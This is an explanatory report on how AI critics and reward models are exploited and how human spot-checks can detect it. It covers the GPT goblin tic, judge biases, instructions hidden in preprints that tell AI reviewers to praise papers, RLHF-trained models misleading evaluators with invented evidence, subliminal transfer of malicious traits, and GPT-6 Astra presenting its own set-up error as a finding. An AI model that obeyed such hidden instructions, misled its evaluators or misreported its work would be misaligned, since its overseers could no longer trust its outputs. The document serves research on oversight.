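Someone who receives one warm answer does not recognize the flattery in it. The testers, who spent much longer with the model, noticed a difference but did not identify it as sycophancy. They had no measurement to weigh against the favourable results.

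### How goblins spread

The goblin habit in OpenAI's later models took longer to trace. In November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, OpenAI counted the model's verbal tics. Since its launch, "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT and "gremlin" 52% more common. Neither increase seemed especially alarming at the time. OpenAI found the source only after GPT-5.4, when mentions of the creatures had become even more frequent.

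An optional "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions asked for playful language, produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". On average, Nerdy responses thus used the word about 78 times as often as other responses.

OpenAI then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the creature words. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. This is better evidence than outsiders could obtain, because it comes from the reward itself, but it doesn't show that the words themselves raised the scores. Answers that mention goblins may also be more playful in other ways, which the reward was meant to encourage. Replacing the creature words with duller nouns and scoring the answers again would help separate the effect of the words from that of the playfulness,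 much as Tiwari and colleagues did when they rephrased mathematical solutions.

Within a single answer, favoring a goblin metaphor may not have been a mistake, because the metaphor can be a reasonable way to sound playful. The fault lies in repeating it across thousands of answers. A critic that scores one answer at a time can't penalize that repetition because it has no access to the other answers.

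A slight preference for a word can cause a large rise in its use. Under a KL penalty with weight $\tau$, the optimal system multiplies an output's relative odds by $e^{\Delta/\tau}$, where $\Delta$ is the output's score advantage. A rise of 175% makes a word 2.75 times as common, which for a rare word requires a $\Delta$ of about $1.01\,\tau$, or a tenth of a point if $\tau = 0.1$. OpenAI hasn't published its training objective, so this calculation shows only how small the preference could be.

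The habit also spread to answers written without the Nerdy instructions, although the reward applied only with them. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both kinds of answer. OpenAI thinks that later training reinforced the habit by reusing the model's own answers as examples. It found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples used to train GPT-5.5.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy personality. Employees who tested it in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, noticed immediately, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress the habit. A habit that at first shows only in aggregate can become obvious once it is common enough,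 but by then it may already be in the next model's training data.

People also had to interpret the word counts. Further searches found that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" were other verbal tics, but most uses of "frog" were appropriate.

### Nonsense that GPT models rate highly

The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* describes how Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, tested OpenAI's models as judges of literary style. Heilig began with a plain text in which a man walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. He then wrote increasingly far-fetched versions using words from chosen categories, such as body parts, film noir atmosphere and technical jargon. He repeatedly asked the models to rate the versions out of 10 for literary quality.

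One of the most extreme versions included the phrase "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum", and the model rated that version highly. Heilig found that the models consistently preferred such nonsense, even with reasoning switched on. He published a first experiment in August 2025, soon after the release of GPT-5, and his later tests extended to GPT-5.4. Adding nonsense to an argument could also change how a model judged the argument, for better or worse.

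Heilig measured these ratings, but the press account gives no scores or sample sizes, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. His explanation for the effect is conjecture. In August 2025, he proposed that OpenAI had optimized GPT-5 to write prose that other language models would rate highly, whether or not people found it coherent. He also argues that because developers use models to judge other models' output, a preference for such prose can pass from one version to the next.

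The proposed mechanism is plausible, since Liu and colleagues' experiments showed that training against AI judges can produce text that the judges rate highly and people would reject. But a model could also rate nonsense highly without ever being trained against a judge, if it learned from its original training data that rare words, mythology and broken syntax often occur in admired experimental writing. Finding the same preference in GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because both models may have learned from similar text.

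Someone with access to OpenAI's models could test whether training against AI judges created the preference for nonsense by giving the same passages to a version saved before reinforcement learning. If that version already preferred the nonsense, the training didn't create the preference, though it might have strengthened it. If the preference appeared only afterwards, researchers could retrain the model with individual rewards left out to find the cause. Outsiders could at least shuffle the words of each passage and have the model score it again. If the score hardly changed, it would depend on the vocabulary rather than on any meaning the model found in the sentences.

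Heilig also noticed that GPT had begun to call some of his earlier test phrases a "literary experiment". He suspected that someone at OpenAI had read his work and taught the model to recognize the phrases. Whether or not he is right, a published exploit becomes unreliable as a test, because a model can learn the published examples and still have the weakness. Each new test needs new phrases of the same kind.

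Henry Shevlin, of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, agreed that such text can bypass a model's judgement, but was not sure that people are so different. He expects nearly every form of intelligence to have blind spots and biases. This is a fair objection to treating the result as unique to machines. For the use of AI judges, it matters more whether people and models fall for the same passages. If they don't, a human reader can catch what the judge missed. Otherwise, human approval is weak evidence too, and developers need readers who know the kind of writing well. Heilig's tests alone can't show whether the same passages fool both, because they measured the models' ratings.

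### Do models prefer text written by models?

A more general bias would affect far more outputs than a tendency to reward nonsense. If an AI judge gives higher scores to text written by models, training a system on its scores could make the system's prose more machine-like without improving anything readers value.

*LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* examined this with summaries of articles. In one test, a model gave each summary a score from 1 to 5. Instead of taking only the score it printed, the researchers averaged the possible scores according to the probability $p_k$ that the model assigned to each:

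$$s = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k\, p_k$$

This scoring method can detect a preference too slight to change the printed number. The study then compared the judge's scores for its own summary and for another source's summary of the same article. For example, if GPT-4 gave its own summary 3.0 and Claude 2's summary 2.0, the Claude summary's share of the combined score would be $2/(2+3) = 0.4$, where 0.5 would mean no preference. GPT-4 was also much better than two weaker models at recognizing its own summaries.

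Similarly, in hiring tests, large models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, overwhelmingly chose résumés with an executive summary that the same model had written. But the two résumés in each comparison belonged to different people, so they differed in more than the summary.

A model may favour its own work because that work is better, because the text is familiar, or because the same stylistic preferences shape both its writing and its judging. In the last case, it would rate anyone's text in that style highly and would not need to recognize its own. Some studies found that the preference persists after accounting for quality, which suggests that quality is not the full explanation but leaves the other two possible.

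The research group Epoch AI gave models real tasks from its own work and graded the results by the standard it expects of employees. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none of six recent models, including the two that top Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met that standard. A judge that preferred a model's work to an employee's on tasks like these would probably be choosing the worse of the two.

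An earlier round of these tests suggests what human graders can catch. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Anyone who checks the set-up can see the mistake, but a judge that reads only the finished report could take it for a discovery. In another task, Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart, while Epoch's own designer made a simple one.

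A judge's preference for machine-written work does the most damage when the competing outputs are similar in quality, as they often are in training that compares many answers to the same prompt. Under the formula that reward models use for comparisons, if a human text is better by 1 point, an unbiased judge would choose it 73% of the time. If the judge adds 2 points to the machine-written text, it chooses that text 73% of the time instead. A 5-point advantage for the human text would still outweigh this bias.

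Knowing who wrote a text can push judgements in the other direction. In *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI*, Haverals and Martin (2025) had 556 people and 13 AI models evaluate passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one small incident in many styles, along with versions written by GPT-4. The evaluators saw the passages without labels, with correct labels and with the labels swapped. Both people and models favoured human writers.

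This is compatible with the other findings because swapping the labels changes the supposed author but not the wording. A model may favour machine-like wording in unlabelled text and still give a lower score to text labelled as machine-written. In both cases, the score depends on something other than quality. Hiding the author's name removes label bias but not the model's preference for a familiar style.

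### Instructions hidden in scientific papers

Shevlin cited academic journals' use of language models to review submissions as an example of a process "ripe for exploitation". Authors had already tried to exploit it. In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported finding 17 preprints (papers posted before peer review) with instructions to AI reviewers hidden in white text on a white background or in extremely small type. Some of the instructions were to give only a positive review.

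Instructions hidden in white text work because a human reviewer sees the displayed or printed page, where white text is invisible against a white background, while a language model often receives text extracted from the file, where white letters look the same as black ones. Unlike with an adversarial example in pixels, anyone who reads the instruction can immediately understand its purpose.

People planted these instructions on purpose, so they aren't evidence that optimization drifts towards invisible signals. They do show that a human check can fail just because the person and the judge inspected different inputs. An editor can easily fix this by reading the extracted text, or by having the judge work from an image of the page, where white-on-white text disappears. Comparing the extracted text with what is visible on the page is safer, because very faint or tiny letters might survive in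 the image.

The International Conference on Machine Learning responded that hiding a prompt in a paper to obtain a favourable review is scientific misconduct. It had banned its 2025 reviewers from writing reviews with language models, but said the ban did not excuse hidden prompts. Some authors had defended the prompts as a way to catch reviewers who broke such rules, but a hidden instruction to include an unusual phrase in the review would catch them just as well without asking for praise.

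## Tests of what people can detect

An editor can easily spot an instruction written in white text by reading the extracted text. But a reviewer checking an image usually has the same pixels as the critic, so the check depends on what people can perceive. Psychologists have measured this with adversarial images, and other researchers have tested how well people recognize AI-generated images and text. Hardly any of these experiments involved a critic that scores quality, so they are better evidence of what reviewers could notice than of how often they would catch an exploited critic.

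### Brief glimpses of altered photographs

*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar et al., 2018) tested whether attacks made for neural networks also mislead people. The 38 participants saw each photograph for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flickering random patterns that interrupt visual processing, and then chose between two classes such as cat and dog. The researchers had altered some photographs by up to 32 of the 255 brightness steps so that ten networks would choose the wrong class. Changes of that size are noticeable on a screen.

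Any added pattern can make a picture harder to recognize, so the researchers also added the same patterns upside down. Flipping them kept their strength but broke their alignment with the photograph. Accuracy was lower with the real attack than with the flipped one in 61 of 91 cases, where each case is one person working on one pair of classes. In another condition, neither of the available answers was right. For example, people had to call an aeroplane a cat or a dog after an attack had pushed the picture towards "dog". They chose the targeted class more often than chance, which a loss of picture quality alone would not explain.

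The effect was small. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, reported in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023) that the attack raised errors by 4 to 9 percentage points over the flipped control. They also criticized the design because the attack may have covered the parts of the picture that distinguish a cat from a dog, which the flipped pattern would not do. When they repeated the cat and dog test without a time limit, people still made more errors with the attack (13.5%) than with the control (8.9%), as one would expect if the attack was hiding those parts.

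A human reviewer also has more than 71 milliseconds to look. Elsayed and colleagues noted that people with unlimited time generally still recognized the original object.

### A slight pull from changes of two brightness steps

Veerabadran and colleagues therefore used smaller changes, of 2 to 16 brightness steps, and let people look for as long as they liked. Participants saw two altered copies of the same photograph, so the original image gave no reason to prefer either, and picked the one that looked more like, say, a cat. Each of the three main experiments had nearly 400 participants.

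In the most informative version of the experiment, people compared two altered copies of the same photograph. For a photograph of an omelette, one copy might be altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks of trials people were asked which copy was more like a cat, and in others which was more like a truck. Anyone who chose the cleaner picture would have given the same answer to both questions. With changes of two brightness steps, people chose the copy altered towards the named category 52% of the time. A neural network that had played no part in making the images did so 85.3% of the time.

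Each of the three versions has a different weakness. An attack that makes a cat more cat-like may just sharpen the picture. In the version that used a mirrored pattern as the control, the real attack looked more distorted, although a further test indicated that people were not choosing on that basis. Asking whether an omelette looks like a cat is odd enough that people may interpret the question differently. Because all three versions gave similar results, a single flaw is unlikely to explain all the results.

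People respond slightly even to a change of two steps, so such a change is not always strictly imperceptible. But the response shows only when researchers pool thousands of forced choices. People made few errors when they classified single altered images, even with changes of 16 steps, so a reviewer who looks at one output would have nothing to report.

The result may matter more for people who train critics. Annotators also compare two similar images and pick one, and a pattern they cannot report might influence some of their choices. A reward model trained on many such choices could then learn the pattern. This is speculative, because participants in the experiments judged which class an image resembled, not which image was better.

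### Guessing what the machine responded to

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people who know that a network gave an image a strange label can guess the label. This is closer to the question facing a developer who suspects a critic. In five of the eight experiments, the images were abstract patterns that networks confidently classified as objects, such as a golden blob labelled "bagel". The images stayed on the screen until people answered.

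With two labels to choose from, people picked the network's label 74% of the time. With 48 labels, 88% of the participants did better than chance, which Zhou and Firestone took as evidence of general agreement between people and machines. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, 2020) objected that this way of counting treats a person who matches the network on 2 images out of 48 the same as one who matches it on all 48. By the same count, about 45% of blindfolded participants would have agreed with the network. Dujmović and colleagues instead calculated the average share of images on which people and the network agreed.

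| Images and choices | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns, network's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterns, network's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterns, 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Images like television static, eight options | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits, nine labels | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a small altered patch, two labels | 73.5% | 50% |
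| Textured 3D objects, two labels | 59.6% | 50% |

Agreement also depended on which other labels people could choose from. For example, a network had labelled an image of a bright orange curve "volcano". Dujmović and colleagues offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as the other options, since these could also contain an orange curve. Agreement was 49.8% with random options but fell to 28.5% across ten images with options chosen this way, where chance was 25%. People had apparently used colour and shape to rule out unlikely labels. When Dujmović and colleagues made new images that looked like television static, people's guesses were no better than chance.

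Reviewers asked to guess what a critic rewards would probably face the same limits. They may succeed if the pattern is visible and they can choose from a short list that includes the right answer. If the pattern looks like noise, they have nothing to reason from. Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could decipher attacks that spread minute changes over every pixel.

### Small changes that transform what people see

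The size of a change is a poor guide to whether people will notice it. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used standard and adversarially trained networks to alter photographs of animals. They limited each change to a straight-line distance of 30, on a scale where two ordinary photographs are typically about 130 apart. Spread evenly over all 150,528 values of an image, a distance of 30 would move each value by about 20 brightness steps. People saw each image for 200 milliseconds and then chose among nine categories.

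Changes of that size hardly affected people's answers when a standard network guided the changes. When a robust network guided them, about 90% of the answers no longer named the original animal. When Gaziv and colleagues chose a target category in advance, people reported it 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected by chance. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so haste does not explain the result. A network comparable to the guiding network was still about twice as sensitive to the changes as people were.

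A pixel limit therefore cannot guarantee that an image keeps its content or that people won't notice the change. The result also adds human evidence that robust critics reward changes people can see, as the classifier experiments suggested. If a critic scored images for resemblance to a dog, such a change might even be a real improvement, since many viewers would agree that they now saw a dog.

That agreement has limits. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to search for pictures about which two robust classifiers confidently disagreed, for instance when one answered "lion" and the other "race car". Like reinforcement learning, the search used only the classifiers' scores, not their gradients. Sixty people then chose between the same two labels with no time limit, and each image received ten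 answers.

The four classifiers matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority of the other viewers predicted those choices 85% to 87% of the time. The classifiers had to average 50%, because one classifier in each disagreeing pair always matches the viewer, but none of the four matched viewers consistently more often than its rivals. This constraint did not apply to 17 other robust classifiers, which had no part in making the images. They agreed with an individual viewer 67.3% of the time on average, while two viewers agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The classifiers that best resisted attacks did not agree with people noticeably more often.

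So optimizing against a robust critic can still produce images that the critic mislabels. But people were often sure of their answers on these images, and even when all ten viewers agreed, they disagreed with the targeted classifiers about half the time. A reviewer who compared the critic's label with the picture would notice many of these errors.

### Recognizing AI-generated images

Researchers have also tested whether people can tell AI-generated images from photographs. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) tested 1,664 people on portraits that ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3 had produced in July 2025. Average accuracy was 85.2%, but two thirds of the pool was AI-generated, so someone who answered "AI" every time would have scored about 67% if the images were drawn evenly from it.

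*We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) found an accuracy of only 54% among 165 users. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), people recognized 76% of AI images and 74% of photographs on average. Much of the gap may come from the choice of images, because Pavão deliberately chose difficult ones, including selected Midjourney pictures. In the second study, accuracy on single AI images ranged from 32% to 99%, so an average reflects the set of pictures as much as human ability. None of these studies tested image generators released in 2026.

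Kim and Kim's participants most often said they relied on texture, a painting-like look or intuition. Among phone users, those who named texture scored 4 percentage points higher than others of the same age and sex who reported otherwise similar strategies, and those who named intuition scored about 2 points higher. Some people evidently notice a difference before they can describe it, much as OpenAI's testers felt that the GPT-4o update was slightly off.

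People on computers scored 3.65 points higher than people on phones, and among phone users accuracy fell by about 0.6 points with each year of age. These are correlations, since people chose their own device.

A reviewer can know that a machine made an image without knowing what a critic rewarded in it. During an image generator's training, every output is AI-generated, and the reviewer has to notice a change from one version to the next. Participants in these studies were also told to look for fakes, whereas a reviewer may not know that anything is wrong.

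### Recognizing AI-generated text

Experience with language models seems to make a great difference to how well people detect AI-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, had people read non-fiction articles, half by human journalists and half by language models working from the same titles. Four readers who rarely or never used language models for writing labelled 57% of the AI articles as AI-written, but also about 52% of the human ones. They did hardly better than chance but rated their confidence at 4 out of 5.

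Five readers who often used such models for writing recognized 92.7% of the AI articles in the same test and wrongly flagged about 3% of the human ones. Their majority vote was wrong on one of 300 articles across five tests. The table shows the share of AI articles they recognized.

| Articles written by | Average of the five | Majority of the five | One reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 100% | 86.7% |
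| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, then paraphrased | 94.7% | 100% | 93.3% |
| o1-pro | 79.3% | 96.7% | 16.7% |
| o1-pro, told to write more like a person | 74.0% | 100% | 0% |

The last column shows the results for one person, who took informal language as a sign of a human author. This worked until a model began to write informally. Another reader, who had never used Claude and relied heavily on words that OpenAI's models overuse, recognized only 80% of Claude's articles as AI-written and wrongly flagged 30% of the human ones. Each person's skill depended partly on knowing particular models, and all of these models date from 2024. The group stayed accurate because its members relied on different cues.

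Inexperienced readers also paid attention to vocabulary, but they treated any unusual word as suspicious. The experienced readers knew which words the models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament". A single "crucial" in an article is harmless, but someone who has read hundreds of outputs can recognize the habit in one article because they remember the others.

The study had only nine readers, too few to show how common this skill is. Russell and colleagues also did not assign anyone to use language models, so people who write well or read closely may be more likely to use them for writing. The team started with one reader who did exceptionally well, then recruited four others with similar backgrounds.

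### How far practice helps

Experiments that train people give better evidence about the effects of practice. *L-WISE* (Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues, 2024) taught novices to sort unfamiliar images, such as four kinds of moth, by telling them after each answer whether it was right. For one group, the researchers used a robust network to select easier pictures at first and to slightly exaggerate the features that distinguish the categories, such as the spots on the wings of one kind of moth, which were enlarged. The exaggeration faded as training went on.

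Both groups then took a test on unaltered pictures. Across moths, skin lesions and tissue samples, the group trained with the network's help scored 33% to 72% further above chance than the control group. For example, if chance were 25% and the control group scored 45%, a 50% gain over its 20-point margin would mean a score of 55%. A network can therefore help people learn to see a feature they had overlooked.

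Buckner mentions augmented-reality headsets as another way people might come to see features that only networks now detect. Developers who suspect a critic could exaggerate whatever raises its score and show reviewers the result. This would work best with a robust critic, because following an ordinary critic's gradient tends to produce what looks like noise.

Training people to spot AI images has had more modest results. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026), 32 US intelligence analysts took a 30-minute lesson with 57 example images. Half the analysts judged image set A before the lesson and set B after it, and the other half did the reverse. The paper reports that analysts improved by 9 percentage points from a baseline of 72%, mainly because they got better at recognizing real photographs.

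Those figures come from a regression term that, in this design, measures how much the two image sets differ in difficulty. The published coefficients imply that accuracy on the same images rose after the lesson by about 6 points on set A and 5 on set B. The average gain was about 8 points on AI images and 3 on real ones. The lesson still seems to have helped, and the paper's separate analysis of how well analysts told AI images from real ones agrees with these smaller gains.

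Kamali and colleagues also review earlier attempts to improve detection. In one, training raised recognition of AI-generated faces by nearly 20 points but lowered recognition of real faces by 5, so people had become more suspicious as well as more skilled. In another, a written checklist without examples made no significant difference. Practice alone may not help much either, since Pavão's users improved little over repeated attempts.

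In Zhou and Firestone's experiment, people improved over eight trials at matching labels to images that look like television static, without any feedback. But all eight images stayed available throughout, so people could rule out those they had already matched. They may have improved without learning to see anything new.

Practice therefore helps people most when a pattern is visible and a teacher, a tool or long experience helps them notice it. Practice cannot make people see detail that is too faint for the eye, but software sometimes can. For example, increasing the contrast revealed the photograph hidden in CycleGAN's maps.

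### When training makes human reviewers less reliable

Practice also depends on the signal staying the same while people learn it. But a system trained for human approval can change in ways that defeat the reviewers' checks. Wen and colleagues (2024) measured this effect of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave people 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether a model's answer was correct, before and after the model was trained this way, and compared the verdicts with the known solutions.

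On questions about long passages, training made the answers more convincing but no more accurate. Evaluators accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% after it. On programming tasks, this false-positive rate rose by 18.3 percentage points.

The trained model supported wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence and with consistent but false arguments. Readers could see every word, so the signal was visible but unrecognized. Zhou's self-play experiment found a similar failure in an AI judge, which accepted tidy but wrong calculations. The time limit probably contributed, because checking an argument against a long passage takes longer than reading it. The result is therefore a warning about quick reviews, and it doesn't show that careful readers with the source and enough time would fail as often.

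### Text that carries a trait nobody can find

Experiments on subliminal learning show that text can also carry information that close inspection does not reveal. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a language model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. Software discarded every output that contained anything except numbers in the permitted format. The researchers then trained another copy of the original model on the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, this copy named the owl about 12% of the time before the training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

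A harmful trait could pass in the same way. When the teacher was a model that gave malicious answers, the researchers also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student still began to give some malicious answers to ordinary questions.

Cloud and colleagues did not find the trait when they inspected the data manually, and language models asked to classify the lists could not identify it reliably. When the researchers put many of the lists into a model's prompt as examples, without changing its weights, the model did not pick up the trait either.

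The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, which suggests that the lists did not contain a general code for "owl". Cloud and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. Suppose the teacher and student start from the same weights, and the teacher's weights then change slightly. A small training step that makes the student imitate the teacher's outputs also moves the student's weights in a direction similar to the teacher's change, whatever the outputs are about.

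*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi and colleagues, 2025) traced much of the effect to a few places in the data where teachers with different preferences would have chosen different tokens. Readers could not find this signal, but it was fragile. Leaving those tokens out of the training removed most of the transfer, and merely paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it.

Nobody rewarded the teacher for hiding a preference, and no judge scored the lists. The experiments show that ordinary-looking text can carry such signals, but not that optimizing against a judge produces them. That would require the judge to give higher scores to text with the hidden pattern. A natural place to look would be a reward model built from the same base model as the system it trains, since a shared starting point made the transfer possible here.

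## How to design a human spot-check

Developers can use detection rates like these to work out in advance what a spot-check could find. Suppose a share $p$ of a system's outputs carries an exploited signal, and a reviewer who inspects one of these outputs notices the signal with probability $d$. If the sample is random and the judgements are independent, the chance that $n$ checks find at least one case is

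$$1 - (1 - pd)^n$$

When 5% of outputs carry the signal, the result depends heavily on $d$.

| Chance of noticing the signal ($d$) | Chance of finding a case in 100 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 92% | 119 |
| 0.1 | 39% | 598 |
| 0.02 | 9.5% | 2,995 |
| 0 | 0% | No number is enough |

More checks can make up for a rare signal, but not for one that reviewers never notice.

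A clean result is also hard to interpret without knowing $d$. If 100 checks find nothing, developers can be 95% confident that $pd$ is below 3%. If reviewers notice half of all cases, that bound puts the share of outputs carrying the signal below about 6%, but if they notice only 2%, every output could carry it. Developers can estimate $d$ by planting outputs with a known exploit in the sample, but the estimate applies only to similar exploits.

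The formula also assumes that every reviewer has the same chance of noticing. Suppose half the reviewers always recognize the signal and the other half never do. The average $d$ is still 0.5, but one reviewer who checks all 100 outputs finds a case only 50% of the time. If five reviewers check 20 outputs each, the chance rises to 86%.

Developers can also raise $p$ by choosing outputs whose scores rose most during training. If 40% of those outputs carry the signal instead of 5%, reviewers who notice it 10% of the time ($d = 0.1$) have a 98% chance of finding at least one case in 100 checks. A sample chosen this way doesn't show how common the signal is across all outputs.

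### False alarms

Reviewers sometimes flag normal outputs. If they do so 2% of the time, 100 checks of normal outputs have an 87% chance of producing at least one flag. A single flag is therefore weak evidence of a problem unless someone can confirm it, for example by redoing a suspicious calculation.

Without such confirmation, developers need a comparison group. They can mix in outputs from before training, hide which version made each one, and compare how often reviewers flag the two kinds. With $p$ at 5%, $d$ at 0.5 and false alarms on 2% of normal outputs, reviewers would flag 4.4% of new outputs and 2% of old ones. Detecting that difference takes about 660 outputs of each kind, assuming a one-sided test with a 5% chance of reporting an increase when there is none and an 80% chance of detecting the assumed one.

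### Pooling many judgements

A signal too faint for any one reviewer to report can still affect many reviewers' choices slightly. To measure this, developers can show reviewers labelled examples from before and after training, followed by new pairs without labels, and ask them to pick the optimized output in each pair. If reviewers are right with probability $q$, the number of independent judgements needed to distinguish this from guessing, by the same test, is about

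$$n \approx \left(\frac{0.82 + 0.84\sqrt{q(1-q)}}{q - 0.5}\right)^2$$

This gives 37 judgements for $q$ = 70%, about 620 for 55% and about 3,900 for 52%, the rate in the experiment with changes of two brightness steps. Reviewers who get no labelled examples may consistently pick the wrong version, so their test should allow for either direction, which takes about 4,900 judgements at 52%.

Judgements by the same person are rarely independent. If each reviewer makes 100 judgements and the correlation between them is only 0.01, the number of judgements required roughly doubles, from 3,900 to 7,700. The prompts also need to vary, because thousands of judgements of the same few images are weak evidence about other images.

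A positive result shows only that training changed the images in a way that affects people's choices. Reviewers could also tell the versions apart if training had improved them.

### Comparing outputs from before and after training

Reviewers can discover that a score is wrong without finding the signal that produced it. In a blind comparison, they see two unlabeled outputs for the same prompt in random order, one from the original system and one from the trained system. They say which is better, and developers check whether the reviewers' preferences match the scores.

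Reward models trained on pairs of answers make this especially simple, because the difference between two scores gives a predicted win rate. Suppose training raised the score by one point on every prompt. The model predicts that people will prefer the new output 73% of the time, or in about 146 of 200 comparisons. If they prefer it in 104, the win rate is 52%, with a 95% confidence interval of 45% to 59%. The score clearly overstated the improvement, even if nobody can say why. The result doesn't show that quality fell, because the interval includes 50%.

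This check can take much less work than looking for the signal. The score predicts a large improvement, so about 30 comparisons are enough to distinguish a true win rate of 73% from an even split. The same approach showed that the learned metric LPIPS usually rated processed images higher, although people usually didn't choose them.

Other scores, such as VMAF points or an AI judge's marks out of 10, don't come with a predicted win rate. Developers can estimate one by having people compare pairs of outputs from the original system whose scores differ by as much as training raised the score. If people prefer the higher-scoring output in 70% of those pairs, but prefer the trained system's output to the original's in only 52% of pairs, the score no longer tracks preference as well as it did. Detecting this difference takes about 90 pairs of each kind. The method doesn't work if the original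 system's outputs never differ that much in score.

The prompts should not have been used to train or choose the final version. Suppose developers compare five versions with the original, each on a separate set of 1,000 prompts. Even if all five are only as good as the original, the one with the highest win rate will win about 51.8% of its comparisons on average, by luck.

An AI judge is an uncertain substitute for human reviewers. Ban and colleagues compared image generators tuned only on a preference reward with the untuned original. When the reward came from their own model, Gemini 3.5 Flash preferred the tuned generator in 50.7% of comparisons and GPT-5.4 in 41.7%. When it came from PickScore, Gemini preferred the tuned generator in 46.1% and GPT-5.4 in 51.7%, so the two judges disagreed about which reward had done more harm.

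### When the comparison fails

A blind comparison is less informative when expert reviewers disagree. The predicted 73% depends on reviewers judging as consistently as the people whose choices trained the critic. Suppose the new output is better in 73% of pairs, but reviewers recognize the better one only 60% of the time. The new system then wins about 55% of comparisons, and a result of 52% in 200 comparisons would no longer show that the score was wrong. The pairs from the original system help here because the same disagreement affects them.

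When quality is hard to judge, reviewers may make the same mistake as the critic. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, people accepted more of the model's wrong answers after it was trained, so a quick blind comparison might have confirmed the critic's score. In such cases, reviewers need the source text, more time or a way to test the answer.

The comparison can also miss a hidden signal that leaves visible quality intact. In the earlier two-feature example, real quality rose by 1 and the score by 11. If both use the reward model's scale, people would prefer the new output 73% of the time, and developers might conclude that training had worked. They would notice the problem only if they compared this rate with the rate implied by the score, which is almost 100%. Even that check would not reveal a habit such as the goblin metaphors, because reviewers may like the new answer in each pair and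 never see the repetition.

### Other checks and their blind spots

Because a blind comparison can miss these failures, other checks are useful alongside it.

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The original system's output beside each new one | Drift in colour, style or tone | Changes too faint to see, and faults in both versions |
| Mild re-encoding or paraphrase, then rescoring | Gains that depend on faint detail or exact wording | Signals that survive the edit |
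| A second critic with different training | Exploits that work on only one critic | Errors that the critics share |
| Exact checks on a subset | Convincing wrong answers | Qualities that software cannot verify |
| Statistics over many outputs | Habits that look normal in each output | Patterns that nobody thought to measure |

In the first check, reviewers describe what has changed between the old and new outputs instead of choosing the better one. Ban and colleagues automated this for excessive realism, but people can also use it to find changes that nobody has named yet. Reviewers can recognize a shared drift more easily when they see 20 old images next to 20 new ones than when they see a single pair.

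Rescoring an output after a mild edit tests whether a gain depends on detail that people don't care about, such as the faint signal in CycleGAN's maps that JPEG compression destroyed. But harmless edits can also change critics' scores for ordinary outputs. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 kinds of edit that should not change which of two answers is better. On chat prompts, the accuracy of a reward model they had trained in the standard way fell from 93.6% to 78.3% across all the edits, and by 5 percentage points for paraphrases alone. Changing only the format of mathematical answers could lower another model's accuracy from more than 95% to 73%.

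A drop in one answer's score is therefore not a reliable alarm. Developers should edit outputs from both versions in the same way and measure how much of the gap between them disappears. If $S$ is the average score before the edit and $S'$ the average after it, the share of the gain that depends on the edited detail is

$$1 - \frac{S'_{\text{new}} - S'_{\text{old}}}{S_{\text{new}} - S_{\text{old}}}$$

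Suppose training raised the average score from 5 to 8, and paraphrasing the outputs lowers these averages to 4.5 and 6. The gain falls from 3 points to 1.5, so half of it depended on the original wording. Reviewers should also compare the paraphrased outputs with the originals, because a paraphrase can remove a quality people value, such as wit.

Wu and colleagues also trained reward models to give paraphrases similar scores. This cut the loss of accuracy on edited chat prompts from 15.3 to 7.9 points, but lowered accuracy on unedited ones from 93.6% to 90.5%.

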